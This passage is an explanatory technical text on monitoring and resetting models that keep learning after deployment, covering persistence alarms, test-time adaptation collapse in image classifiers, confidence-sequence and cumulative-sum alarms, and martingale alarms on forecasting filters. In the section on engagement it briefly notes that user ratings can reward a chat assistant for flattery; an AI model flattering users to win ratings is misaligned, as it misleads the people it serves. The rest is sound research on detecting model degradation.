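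Suppose one ten-minute period in 20 exceeds the threshold by chance. A rule that reacts to a single period would raise about seven false alarms a day. If the periods are independent, requiring two in a row reduces this to about one every three days. In practice, bad periods tend to cluster, so the benefit is smaller.

A persistence rule takes longer to detect a fault. In the logging example, the model learns nearly all of the false rate before two ten-minute periods have passed. The rule can also miss a fault that comes and goes. If a feed repeatedly fails for ten minutes and then works for ten, no two consecutive periods are bad.

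The alarm in Amazon's example is also set to treat missing data as acceptable, so it stays off if the monitoring feed stops. It combines errors from both versions, so a fault in the old version can stop the deployment of a healthy new one. AWS suggests monitoring only the new version if the old one already produces errors.

This alarm protects deployments by detecting failed requests, so it would miss a click model that answers every request promptly but predicts half the true probability. The automatic rollback also doesn't cover anything the model learns after the deployment is complete. An operator could use the same persistence rule to halt learning, but would have to apply it to a signal such as the ratio of recorded to billed clicks. That ratio is steady enough for the rule to use much shorter periods.

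### When engagement misleads

A system that recommends videos or articles learns from clicks, viewing time and other engagement in much the same way, but it has no billed clicks to check the log against. Engagement also varies for reasons unrelated to the model. People may read more work-related articles on a Friday than on a Saturday, so a breaker that compared each day with the previous one could trip every weekend. Comparing with the same hour a week earlier removes this weekly cycle but fails on public holidays. A better reference is a randomly chosen group of users who get recommendations from a frozen copy of the model at the same time.

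After an update, users may click on unfamiliar recommendations out of curiosity and lose interest within days. If the breaker uses those first days as its reference, the return to normal looks like a decline. A gate that tests an update for only one day may approve it because of the initial curiosity. To separate novelty from lasting improvement, the operator can introduce the update to one random group a few weeks before another and compare the two groups on the same day.

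Engagement can also rise because the service has become worse. A misleading headline might get twice as many clicks as an honest one, even if most readers leave within seconds. A search engine with poor results may record more searches because people have to try again. Users' ratings can similarly reward a chat assistant for flattery. In each case, the model can predict its target accurately and without bias, and its log can be intact, so none of the monitors described above would detect a problem.

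Operators can watch for quick exits, complaints and survey answers, but an update that reduces quick exits may only have made people slower to notice that they are wasting their time. Whether users keep coming back is a better measure of how well the service works for them, but it takes far longer to collect. Suppose 90% of users with a frozen recommender are still active after a month, compared with 89% of users with the learning one. The company needs about 15,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large service can easily find that many, but it still has to wait a month for the result, and a model that updates hourly will have changed 720 times by then.

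## Image classifiers that adapt without labels: alarms and resets

The operator of an image classifier may never find out which of the classifier's answers were right, whereas a recommendation service can find out within a month whether its users stayed. For example, a delivery robot's camera takes pictures all day, and nobody labels them. Test-time adaptation lets a deployed classifier update itself using only unlabeled images. Researchers developed it because image quality changes after deployment, for instance when fog comes in, dust gathers on a lens or a sensor wears out.

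### Learning from unlabeled images

A classifier gives each image a probability for every class. Tent, a 2021 method that many later ones build on, updates the classifier to make these probabilities more one-sided. It measures how spread out they are by their entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the classes. With two classes, a 60/40 prediction has an entropy of 0.67, a 90/10 prediction 0.33 and a fully certain one 0. For each batch of images, Tent slightly adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average entropy. It changes only the scale and shift parameters of the normalization layers, which make up about 53,000 of the 25.5 million parameters in one common network.

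This can raise accuracy if the class the model already favors is correct often enough. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested a standard network on heavily corrupted photographs from 1,000 classes. It classified 18.0% of them correctly without adaptation and 43.8% with ETA, a refinement of Tent that skips uncertain predictions and images similar to earlier ones.

But Tent lowers the entropy even when the favored class is wrong. An update on a wrong 60/40 prediction moves it toward a wrong 90/10, and the next update starts from there. A model that puts every image in the same class with full confidence has an entropy of zero, the best possible score. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, recorded a network approaching this state. As it began to give every image the same answer, the gradients (which set the size of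 each update) grew suddenly and then fell almost to zero.

Researchers call this self-reinforcing decline model collapse. By the end, the updates are so small that further learning would do little to reverse it, even if the images became clear again.

Press and colleagues use a broader definition, in which an adapting model has collapsed once it is less accurate than a frozen copy of the original. They built streams of 7.5 million images in which one kind of corruption gradually gives way to another. On the easiest streams, Tent averaged 3.9% accuracy, compared with 34.1% for the frozen model. ETA had looked stable in an earlier test of 750,000 images, but on the longer streams of medium difficulty it averaged 1.1%, compared with 17.3% for the frozen model. A related method, EATA, adds a penalty for moving parameters away from their original values. With the same network, it stayed more accurate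 than the frozen model, but with a vision transformer it averaged 38.5% on the medium streams, compared with 42.0% for the frozen model.

### Checking the same threshold every day

If some labels are available, the obvious breaker is a fixed limit on the error rate. Suppose an expert labels 200 images a day, the classifier's true error rate is a steady 5%, and learning halts if that day's measured error exceeds 8%. The probability of a false alarm is 2.4% on any one day, but the probability of at least one is 52% within 30 days and 89% within 90.

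Pooling all the data collected so far makes each measurement more precise but doesn't remove the problem. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when used once, repeating it on all the data so far after each of ten equal batches raises that chance to about 19%, and every further test raises it more. A stricter threshold would cause fewer false alarms but would also miss small, lasting increases.

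### Adding up the excess

A cumulative sum, long used in factory quality control, detects small lasting increases by adding up the daily excess. With a baseline error of 5% and an allowance of 1 point, only errors above 6% count:

new sum = max(0, old sum + today's error − 6)

The breaker trips when the sum reaches 6. Each day at 8% adds 2, so the breaker trips on the third such day in a row. A single day at 9% adds 3, but each normal day at 5% subtracts 1, so the sum is back at zero after three normal days.

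With 200 labeled images a day, this rule raises a false alarm about once a year, whereas the fixed 8% threshold raises one about every six weeks. But if the true error rises to 8%, the cumulative sum takes three or four days on average to trip, compared with a little over two for the fixed threshold.

The allowance also means the alarm can miss an error rate that settles at 5.8%, because the sum would rarely grow large. If the system runs long enough, a false alarm will eventually occur.

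### A bound that holds at every check

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed an alarm that limits the chance of ever raising a false one. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extended it to models that keep learning. The alarm uses four quantities:

- The running risk is the model's expected error rate, averaged over all steps since deployment.
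- The lower bound, L, is an estimate that very probably stays below the running risk at every step.
- The upper bound, U, is a value that the original model's error rate on its original kind of data very probably doesn't exceed. The operator computes it once, from labeled images.
- The tolerance, ε, is the increase in error that the operator is willing to accept.

The alarm sounds when L > U + ε.

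An ordinary 95% bound holds at one chosen step, but L has to hold at all steps at once. A crude solution is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the steps, with half for the first, a sixth for the second, a twelfth for the third and so on. These fractions add up to 1, so the total chance of error never exceeds 5%. The resulting bound is looser. After 1,000 labeled images, a standard inequality gives an ordinary bound 3.9 percentage points below the measured error rate and a crude all-steps bound 9.2 points below it. Statisticians call a series of bounds that all hold at once a confidence sequence. Schirmer and colleagues use a more refined one that accounts for how much the errors vary.

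A false alarm occurs when L exceeds U + ε even though the true increase is within the tolerance. This can happen only if L is above the true running risk at some step or U is below the true original error rate. Schirmer and colleagues allowed a 17.5% chance of the first mistake and 2.5% of the second, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 20%, however long the system runs. This guarantee requires no assumption about how the images change, but it does require independent samples, and consecutive frames from one camera are not independent.

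For an adapting model, the running risk is the average of the error rates of its successive versions, each measured on the images it received. The reference is still the original model, so a slow decline in performance can't shift it.

The alarm is less sensitive than its tolerance suggests because the bounds are wide. Under Schirmer and colleagues' formula, U is about 6 points above the measured original error when the calibration set has 1,000 labeled images. Their tolerance is 5 points, so the alarm sounds only when the lower bound on the running risk is about 11 points above that measurement. They report that 100 calibration images worked almost as well, which is hard to reconcile with the formula, because U would then be 19 points above the measured error.

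### Monitoring without labels

Test-time adaptation has no labels for new images, so Schirmer and colleagues use the model's uncertainty as a proxy for error. Uncertainty is 1 minus the highest class probability, so if that probability is 70%, the uncertainty is 0.3. Their monitor flags every image whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold and uses the share of flagged images to calculate a lower bound on the error rate.

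The calculation starts from a simple identity:

errors = flagged images − flagged but correct + unflagged but wrong

The operator can count the flagged images in deployment but can't tell which of them the model classified correctly. The monitor therefore takes the share of new images that are flagged and subtracts the share of original labeled images that were flagged but classified correctly. The result is a minimum error rate because it leaves out unflagged mistakes. For example, if 8% of the original images were flagged but correct and 45% of the new images are flagged, the error rate is at least 37%.

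The key assumption is that needless flags don't increase much in deployment. The share of images that are flagged but correctly classified must not rise by more than the share that are misclassified but not flagged. In the example, if the model had only become less confident and 25% of new images were flagged but correct, the true error could be as low as 20%, and the bound of 37% would be wrong. The probabilities can be inaccurate, but high uncertainty must still separate mistakes from correct answers, which the operator can't check without labels.

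With a fixed uncertainty threshold, the monitor would miss a collapse, because a collapsed model makes every prediction with high confidence. The monitor would flag nothing and estimate a low error. Schirmer and colleagues therefore recalculate the threshold after every update. They run the updated model on the labeled calibration images and choose the threshold that best balances catching mistakes against flagging correct answers. A collapsed model is wrong on nearly all of these images, so the best threshold flags nearly everything, and the estimated error rises.

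This makes the calibration set a small labeled test that the learning process can't alter. An operator could also track the model's accuracy on it directly, which would reveal a collapse but miss new images that the model handles badly. Repeating the test takes a lot of computation. In the ImageNet experiments, the model processed 1,000 calibration images for every 32 new ones. Schirmer and colleagues suggest recalibrating less often, which would reduce the computation but might delay detecting a collapse.

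### What the alarm caught and missed

Schirmer and colleagues tested the alarm on three datasets:

- ImageNet-C consists of ordinary photographs with artificial corruptions at five levels of severity. They used only random noise.
- Yearbook contains 33,431 portraits of American high school students, which the model classifies by gender. Its training portraits date from 1930 to 1969 and its test portraits from 1970 to 2013.
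- FMoW-Time contains 141,696 satellite images in 62 categories of land use, with training images from 2002 to 2014 and test images from 2015 to 2017.

The main tests covered four adaptation methods. Tent and SAR, which is Niu and colleagues' method, reduce prediction entropy. SHOT learns partly from the model's own predicted labels. CoTTA learns from predictions averaged over altered versions of each image and repeatedly resets a few parameters to their original values.

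On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, the alarm went off within 25 steps (fewer than 800 images) for every method. It also detected the rise in error on Yearbook. It did not go off on uncorrupted photographs or on the satellite images, where the error rose steadily but stayed within the limit. A simpler monitor that treated the uncertainty as the error raised a false alarm for CoTTA on uncorrupted photographs and missed the rise on Yearbook for every method.

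To test whether the alarm detects collapse, Schirmer and colleagues ran Tent with a very large step size on mildly corrupted images. They increased the alarm's tolerance to 20 points so that the mild corruption alone would not trigger it. After a few updates, the model put every image in the same class, and the alarm went off soon afterwards. The alarm can therefore detect a sudden, complete collapse, but a gradual one over millions of images is harder to detect.

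The alarm failed for two methods that adapt only the network's last layer. These methods rescale that layer at each update, which made the uncertainty nearly the same for all images at the start. The bound became so loose that the alarm missed severe corruption. Replacing uncertainty with the distance between an image's features and the nearest class's typical features fixed the problem. An operator would have to know about the problem before choosing the proxy, since the alarm gives no sign that it has failed.

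The key assumption held in most tests, but it failed throughout the run for the frozen model on severely corrupted images. The monitor never recalculates its threshold for a frozen model, so an operator who freezes learning after an alarm can't rely on the same monitor to check whether the frozen model is still good enough.

### The weight of a long history

The running risk gives the same weight to every step since deployment, so a long good record delays the alarm. Suppose a classifier runs for 1,000 steps at a 5% risk, which then jumps to 25%. After n more steps, the true running risk is

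(1,000 × 5 + 25n) / (1,000 + n)

The running average passes 7% after about 111 bad steps, and uncertainty in the bounds delays the alarm further. After 10,000 good steps, it would take about 1,111 bad steps. A cumulative sum with an allowance of 1 point would grow by 19 points on average at each bad step, however long the system had been running well.

The average is also slow to recover. If an engineer fixes the fault after 200 bad steps, the running risk is 8.3%, and it takes 800 normal steps to fall to 7%. The average is therefore a poor signal for deciding when learning may resume.

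Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, address the delay by building one series of bounds forward from the start and another backward from the present. If the two no longer overlap, a change has probably occurred. The expected delay is shorter when the increase in risk is larger. Schirmer and colleagues suggest a similar direction for cases in which late detection does far more harm than a false alarm. The operator would no longer limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm and would control only the average time between false alarms, as a cumulative sum does. Other sequential alarms, including one based on betting martingales, monitor changes in the model's entropy, which don't necessarily mean more mistakes.

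### Resetting after abnormal confidence

Schirmer and colleagues' procedure stops adaptation when the alarm is triggered, but stopping does not repair a model that has already collapsed. Resetting the model is easy because methods such as Tent change so few parameters. Resets hurt the robot-failure monitors in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, but those monitors could learn from labeled outcomes. Without labels, a collapsed image classifier may have no other way to recover.

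SAR, a method by Niu and colleagues, first tries to prevent collapse. It skips images with high entropy because they often produce large, unreliable updates. It also searches for parameter settings at which small changes have little effect on the entropy. *Adapt in the Wild*, a 2025 extension, adds terms that act on the network's internal features. As a last resort, SAR keeps a moving average of the entropy and resets the adapted parameters when this average falls below a small threshold, which indicates that the model has become too confident.

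Niu and colleagues measured what this rule added when images arrived grouped by class, which is a difficult case. It raised a vision transformer's average accuracy over 15 kinds of corruption from 54.5% to 58.2%. Accuracy rose from 19.7% to 49.1% on images with artificial snow and from 22.1% to 48.3% on those with frost, but did not change for the other 13 kinds.

For a second network, the rule made no difference to average accuracy. On snow images, for example, the adapted network reached 22.5% with the rule, while the same network without adaptation reached 40.4%. A model can become much worse than its frozen copy without becoming confident enough for the rule to help. The rule can also trigger when nothing is wrong, because a run of clear, easy images also lowers the entropy.

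### Resetting on a schedule

Press and colleagues dropped the trigger and reset ETA to its original parameters every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images, a method they called RDumb. Its accuracy averaged 37.9% across their long streams and two shorter tests, compared with 35.5% for EATA, the best earlier method, and 25.8% for ETA without resets.

Periodic resetting works because ETA learns quickly and deteriorates slowly. On the corruptions that Press and colleagues used for tuning, ETA reached its highest accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then declined more slowly than it had improved. After a reset, the model therefore needs only a short period to relearn. Accuracy was similar with resets every 500 steps (46.0%), 1,000 steps (46.7%) and 2,000 steps (46.4%), but only 42.1% with resets every 125 steps, because the model kept losing what it had just learned.

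A small calculation shows why the best interval is so forgiving. Let c be the total accuracy lost to relearning after a reset, added up over the affected steps, and d the further accuracy lost with each step of gradual decline. With a reset every T steps, the average loss per step is

c/T + dT/2

which is smallest at T = √(2c/d). If relearning costs 10 points for 100 steps, c is 1,000. If the model then loses 0.002 points per step, the best interval is 1,000 steps and the average loss is 2 points. Halving or doubling the interval raises it only to 2.5.

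The most extreme approach is to reset the model after every image. MEMO, one of the methods Niu and colleagues used for comparison, adapts to each image separately and then restores the original parameters, so neither errors nor useful changes carry over to the next image. With the vision transformer, it reached 39.1% accuracy on the images in class order, above the frozen model's 29.9% but far below SAR's 58.0%.

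Even with scheduled resets, adaptation can be less accurate than leaving the model frozen. With one type of network, a Swin transformer, RDumb averaged 8.0% accuracy on the hardest streams, while the frozen model averaged 9.3%. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also objects that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that the same interval is unlikely to suit every case.

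### Resetting only part of the network

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, measured these drops on the hardest streams by comparing accuracy over the ten batches before each of RDumb's resets with accuracy over the ten batches after it. About 60% of the resets raised accuracy immediately, by 4.32 points on average. The other 40% lowered it by an average of 11.55 points, and the model then took an average of 214 batches to recover. Across all resets, accuracy initially fell by about 2 points on average. The scheduled resets still helped overall, raising ETA's average accuracy on these streams from 0.3% to 9.8%.

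Lim and colleagues propose a triggered reset that discards less. Their signal is the concentration of the predictions in a batch. They average the model's raw class scores over the batch, convert the averages to probabilities and take the negative entropy. With 1,000 classes, this gives −6.9 if the probability is spread evenly over all of them, −2.3 if it is spread evenly over ten and 0 if it falls entirely on one. Niu and colleagues' rule can fail to distinguish a collapsed model from a good model that is confident about every easy image. This signal separates them because a collapsed model gives the same answer for every image, while a good model's answers vary.

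The reset occurs when the concentration exceeds its moving average. That average starts high to prevent resets while the model is still collecting a record of normal values. The size of the excess determines how many layers to reset, starting with those nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. If the rule calls for half of 15 layers, it resets the last eight. Lim and colleagues also keep an average of past parameters and pull the most important current parameters toward it, to preserve knowledge that may be useful again.

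They compared the approaches on the streams that Press and colleagues had designed. One set of tests used ETA and another used ROID, which keeps mixing the original parameters back into the adapted ones. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ETA, no resets | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| ETA, full reset every 1,000 steps | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
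| ETA, triggered partial resets | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| ROID, no resets | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID, full reset every 1,000 steps | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID, triggered partial resets | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

The new method did best throughout, most clearly on the hard streams, but it still misclassified more than three-quarters of the images there. With ROID, it took 0.200 seconds per batch, compared with 0.125 for scheduled resets. ETA's 19.0% on the medium streams is far above the 1.1% Press and colleagues reported, so the timing of a collapse may depend heavily on software details.

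About 38% of the new method's resets were harmful, nearly the same share as with the schedule, but each harmful reset did much less damage than under the schedule. After harmful resets, the new method lost 2.50 points on average and recovered in 32 batches.

### When a schedule beats a trigger

Another experiment by Lim and colleagues suggests that timing alone matters less than their paper's title implies. On one set of streams, they kept the trigger but made every reset a full one. Average accuracy was 35.39%, the same as with full resets every 1,000 steps. The complete method, with partial resets, reached 38.32%. When they kept the partial resets but replaced the trigger with a fixed interval, accuracy was 35.86%. However, that interval was 20,000 steps, so the result is weak evidence about how a well-chosen schedule would perform.

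Scheduled resets work better than alarms when no signal gives a reliable warning. Press and colleagues found, for example, that parameters grow during a collapse, but the growth becomes noticeable only after accuracy has fallen, so a reset triggered by it would always come too late. A schedule also can't lock up as the echo canceller's freeze did, and it limits how long any collapse can last. With a reset every 1,000 steps, a collapse that begins at a random moment lasts 500 steps on average, even if no monitor detects it.

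A full reset works best when the model relearns quickly and its old knowledge is worth little. If the same conditions return, the model has lost knowledge it could have used again. Lim and colleagues repeated a sequence of four severe image corruptions 20 times. With scheduled resets, ROID's accuracy barely improved, from 35.6% in the first round to 35.8% in the last. With triggered partial resets, it rose from 35.7% to 43.0%.

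Triggered resets also work better than scheduled ones when changes come at irregular intervals. Lim and colleagues tested this by making each corruption last for 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 batches, chosen at random. On the hard version of this stream, scheduled resets lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while triggered partial resets raised it to 21.6%. ETA collapses without resets, and even scheduled ones raised its accuracy from 1.8% to 11.9%. A poor schedule can therefore help a fragile method a lot, even though it slightly harms a stable one.

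A trigger needs a threshold, and late resets do far more harm here than false alarms. When Lim and colleagues lowered the threshold to provoke more false alarms, accuracy improved on the stream they tested. With ETA on the repeated corruptions, a small delay in the trigger reduced average accuracy from 36.9% to 28.3%, below the 35.9% that ETA reached without any resets. The delay let damaged parameters into the average of past parameters, and the method then kept pulling the model back toward them, which had the same effect as rolling back to a version saved after the fault began.

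An operator can use both kinds of reset, so that a trigger resets the model early and a maximum interval forces a reset if the trigger fails. Neither fixes the underlying cause, because the model immediately starts learning again from the same kind of images. The frequency of resets is therefore a useful signal. If a classifier that used to reset once a week starts resetting every hour, an engineer should find out whether the camera is broken or the original model no longer suits the images it receives.

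## Forecasting models that monitor their own errors

Errors are easier to monitor in forecasting than in classifying unlabeled images, because the correct answer eventually arrives. If a model predicts tomorrow's electricity use, tomorrow's meter readings show how far off it was. The learning process can use these errors to update the model, and a breaker can monitor the same errors. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, tested a breaker of this kind that had a mathematical limit on false alarms, and found that the limit did not hold.

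The experiments used three general-purpose forecasting models (TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5) with frozen parameters. Each model predicted the next 96 values of a data stream from the last 96. Of the five public streams, two tracked the oil temperature of electrical transformers, and the others tracked weather, electricity use and road traffic. Time steps ranged from ten minutes to an hour.

All the learning took place in a small filter that corrected each model's output. For each of the 96 positions in a forecast, the filter learned two numbers:

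corrected forecast = slope × original forecast + intercept

A Kalman filter corrected the model's forecasts using slopes and intercepts. The slopes started at 1 and the intercepts at 0, which left the forecasts unchanged. The filter adjusts these values more when its estimates are uncertain and less when the data are expected to be noisy. It also learned how noisy the data were and how quickly to discount old observations. The original model, without the filter, was kept frozen for comparison.

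A real system has to wait 96 steps to check a whole forecast. Han and colleagues tested the filter with this delayed feedback and, as a diagnostic, with immediate feedback, in which it received all 96 true values as soon as it had made its forecast. No real system could do that, because those values lie in the future.

### A bet against the errors

The alarm reduces each forecast's errors to one score. It squares the 96 errors, divides each square by the variance the filter predicts, and adds up the results. If the filter has estimated the noise correctly, the average score is 96.

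The alarm then ranks the new score against earlier ones. The rank, p, is roughly the share of scores at least as large as the new one, with ties broken at random, so an unusually bad forecast has a small p. If every order of the scores is equally likely, p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that p will be small. One possible bet multiplies the wealth by 0.5/√p. A p of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, a p of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p of 0.81 multiplies it by about 0.56. The factor averages exactly 1 over all values of p between 0 and 1, so the game is fair. This makes the wealth a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. The alarm divides the starting wealth among 19 bets of this type, from cautious to aggressive.

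The alarm trips when the wealth reaches 20. Ville's inequality limits how often this can happen by chance:

probability that the wealth ever reaches c ≤ 1/c

For c = 20, the limit is 5%, however long the system runs. Suppose the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If this happened in more than one game in 20, the average final wealth would exceed 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The confidence-sequence alarm for image classifiers has the same kind of lifetime limit.

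The inequality requires every bet to be fair given everything that came before. This alarm's bets are fair if the scores are interchangeable, which means their order must carry no information. The scores can follow any distribution.

The alarm that Han and colleagues ran with the filter had no formal guarantee because, unlike the textbook version, it ranked each score against only the last 250 and reset the wealth to 1 after every trip. They therefore also applied the textbook version to the saved scores.

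### Successive forecasts share their targets

A model that issues a 96-hour forecast every hour predicts 95 of the same hours at 1 p.m. as it did at noon. A single strange hour therefore affects 96 scores in a row, and the alarm counts each of them as new evidence.

A short run of such low scores is enough to trip the breaker. If p stays at 0.1, the bet above multiplies the wealth by 1.58 at every step, so seven steps raise it from 1 to nearly 25. Seven consecutive values of 0.1 or less would have a probability of one in ten million if the scores were independent, but when forecasts overlap, a single afternoon of poor forecasts could produce them.

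Han and colleagues prove that overlapping scores are not interchangeable, even if the filter is perfect and the noise is independent from one hour to the next. If the scores were interchangeable, every pair would have the same correlation, but scores k steps apart have a correlation of (96 − k)/96. This is 0.99 for neighbors and 0 for scores 96 steps apart, which are independent.

They then simulated 60 runs of 20,000 steps in which nothing harmful happened. In one version, each forecast had fresh target values, and in the other, successive forecasts shared them, as they would in practice. With a filter that was already correct and did not learn, the textbook alarm tripped in 2 or 3 runs with fresh values, depending on the random tie-breaks, and in 58 or 59 with shared ones. With a learning filter, it tripped in 1 or 2 runs with fresh values and in 54 or 55 with shared ones.

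One remedy is to use only every 96th score, so that no two scores share a target value. Han and colleagues prove that this restores the guarantee for a filter that is already correct. For a learning filter, it greatly reduced the alarms, but there is no proof, because each score still depends on everything the filter learned before. Spacing also slows detection, since an alarm on an hourly stream would get only one score every four days.

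Learning can trip the alarm even without shared values. In another simulation, the noise in every forecast was fresh and the underlying process stayed the same, but the working alarm tripped between 33 and 42 times in each of 60 runs. The filter was still learning how noisy the data were. As its estimate improved, the average score rose from about 90 to 96, so each new score tended to be larger than the earlier ones, and this triggered the alarm. When Han and colleagues fixed the noise estimate, only 1 to 3 runs had an alarm, and when they let the filter learn for 2,000 steps before monitoring began, none did.

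### Alarms on the real streams

On the five real streams, the textbook alarm tripped in all 180 runs without added corruption. If the scores had been interchangeable, it would have been expected to trip in at most 9. Raising the threshold barely helped, because in a set of 90 runs the wealth reached a million every time and 100 million in 80 runs.

Some of these trips may have been caused by real changes in the weather or the traffic. Spacing the scores gives some indication of how much the overlap contributed. With immediate feedback, the alarm tripped in 63% of short blocks of consecutive scores, but in 3% of equally long series of scores spaced 96 steps apart. With delayed feedback, the figures were 67% and 4%. Many of these series came from the same runs, so the percentages describe the five streams and aren't estimates of a general false-alarm rate.

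The alarm also tripped without any learning. When Han and colleagues applied it to the frozen models' errors, it tripped in all 45 runs, or in 39 when they scaled the errors more like the filter does. On four of the five streams, the alarm would therefore have failed even if no filter had been learning from the same errors. On the fifth, weather, it tripped in only 3 of 9 runs on the frozen models' rescaled errors but in all 9 on the filter's, so learning seems to have added much of the dependence there.

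Alarms from outside this family also performed poorly. A cumulative sum alarm designed for independent scores tripped in all 180 runs. Another, with a threshold set to allow for dependence, still tripped in 144, though much later.

### When learning hides a change

Alarms can also fail in the opposite direction. In another test, Han and colleagues shifted every target value from a certain point onward by a fixed amount, close to one standard deviation of the data. They monitored the errors of both the filter and the frozen model with a related alarm that used every 96th score.

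When the alarm monitored the frozen model's errors, it tripped within 960 steps of the shift in 28 of 45 runs. It never tripped on the filter's errors, or on the frozen model's errors in matching runs without the shift. On the four streams other than weather, the filter's scores rose to between 1.6 and 5.5 times their earlier average for the first 96 steps, then mostly returned to that average or fell well below it. An alarm that samples one score in every 96 would pick up at most one high value. The frozen model's scores stayed at 14 to 17 times their earlier average for at least 2,000 steps.

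The alarm on the frozen model's errors had no false alarms in that short window, but it tripped 0.76 times on average over a whole run without the shift. The 45 runs also come from only five streams, so they offer limited variety. Within 480 steps, the alarm tripped in all 27 runs on three streams and in none of the 18 on the other two. When the shift was three times as large, it tripped in all 45 runs within 960 steps.

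The lack of alarms on the filter's errors is harmless if the shift reflects a real change in the world. With realistic feedback, the filter's error after the shift was between 16% and 73% of the frozen model's on the four streams other than weather. But if a faulty sensor had shifted the values, the filter would have learned the fault just as quickly, as the click model did with its broken log.

The alarm on the frozen model's errors can't separate these two cases either. Han and colleagues tested how this affects a breaker by connecting the alarm to two responses. Both froze the filter for 480 steps. One kept using the filter's existing corrections, and the other switched to the frozen model's forecasts. The table gives the median error relative to a filter with no breaker, so values below 1 are improvements.

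| Response to an alarm | Feedback | Temporary false values | Lasting real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the filter and keep its corrections | Immediate | 1.14 | 1.42 |
| Freeze the filter and keep its corrections | Delayed | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| Switch to the frozen model | Immediate | 0.67 | 6.66 |
| Switch to the frozen model | Delayed | 0.70 | 1.99 |

Switching to the frozen model reduced the error by about a third when the data were false, but at least doubled it when the change was real. Freezing alone increased the error in every case, probably because the alarm came too late. After the lasting change, the median detection delay was 405 steps with immediate feedback and 501 steps (about three weeks of hourly data) with delayed feedback. The filter had absorbed most of the shift within the first 96 steps, so a freeze would preserve false corrections that further learning could have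 removed. Han and colleagues designed these exploratory tests after seeing their main results.

### Damage from the response

In the main experiments, an alarm did not stop learning. It sped learning up, on the assumption that the world had changed and the filter needed to catch up. The response had three parts:

- A reset multiplied the filter's uncertainty about its corrections by four.
- A boost made the filter expect its corrections to change ten times as much as usual, and faded over 50 steps.
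- An override set the rate at which the filter forgot old data to a fixed value for the same 50 steps.

The reset makes the filter follow new data more closely. Suppose its uncertainty about a correction is 1 and the noise in the data is 4, both measured as variances. The filter then moves the correction 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the way toward the one implied by the latest value. If the reset raises the uncertainty to 4, the filter moves the correction 4/(4 + 4), or 50%, of the way. If the latest value is an extreme error, the correction ends up much further off than it would have without the reset.

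The weather stream contained such an event, which lasted three steps. With immediate feedback, the complete response made the filter diverge on two of the three forecasting models, meaning its average error exceeded 100 times that of a simple seasonal forecast. The reset alone made the filter diverge on the same two models in every repetition. When Han and colleagues removed only the reset, the final error on this stream was 0.14 to 0.43, lower than the 0.36 to 3.58 of a filter with no alarm. The frozen models, with no filter, did about as well or better, at 0.13 to 0.16.

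This is strong evidence about one event but weak evidence about resets in general, because the repetitions used the same data with different random numbers. When feedback was delayed, the filter survived the event even with the reset, but removing the reset still lowered its error in all 20 repetitions on each model.

The filter also had a simpler safeguard, a fixed cutoff that weakened or skipped an update after an extreme error. Its designers intended it to affect one step in 1,000, but it affected about a third of steps on uncorrupted data. It still worked well against isolated false values. When Han and colleagues corrupted 5% of the feedback with single spikes, an unprotected filter's error rose to about four times its normal level on three of the five streams, while a filter with the cutoff stayed within 5% of its normal error on all five.

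Stuck values, which imitate a feed repeating the same reading, had the opposite effect. On the four streams other than weather, the error of the filter with the cutoff rose to between 2.7 and 14.8 times its normal level, while the unprotected filter's error never exceeded 2.8 times its normal level. The likely cause resembles the echo canceller's self-prolonging freeze. Once the filter has learned the stuck value, correct values look extreme, and the cutoff rejects the updates that would repair the filter.

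Combining safeguards did not reliably help. One version of the response had no reset and could not restart itself during its 50 steps. With immediate feedback, it diverged in 47 of 450 runs when the cutoff stayed active, but in 1 of 450 when an alarm suspended the cutoff.

### Was the learning worth protecting?

A breaker is useful only if the learning it protects makes the model perform better than a frozen copy. Immediate feedback included 95 of the 96 values that the next forecast had to predict, and with it the filter beat the frozen model in 12 of 15 combinations of model and stream. Han and colleagues repeated the comparison with two kinds of feedback that a real system could have. With delayed feedback, the filter lost all 15 comparisons, and its median error was 60% higher than the frozen model's. When it received each true value as soon as that value became available, it lost 14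 of 15, and its median error was 34% higher.

The filter's short memory was part of the problem. When Han and colleagues set its memory to a much longer fixed length, the median disadvantage with delayed feedback shrank from 60% to 5%. The filter still rarely beat the frozen model, so the best circuit breaker for these streams would have kept this filter off from the start.

ORCA, a method from other researchers that the same study tested, did much better. It learns to predict a frozen model's errors from the model's recent input and forecast. With delayed feedback, it reduced the error by 5% to 29% in all 12 combinations that did not involve weather, and left the error roughly unchanged on weather. The filter's losses therefore don't show that learning after deployment is useless for forecasting. The comparison is not entirely fair, because ORCA used the recent input and the filter did not.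 ORCA also had more data to learn from before the test, but giving the filter the same data made almost no difference.

ORCA's errors also tripped the textbook alarm in all 45 runs. The alarm therefore tripped for a method that improved the forecasts, one that made them worse, and frozen models, so on these streams a trip gives almost no information about whether learning should stop.

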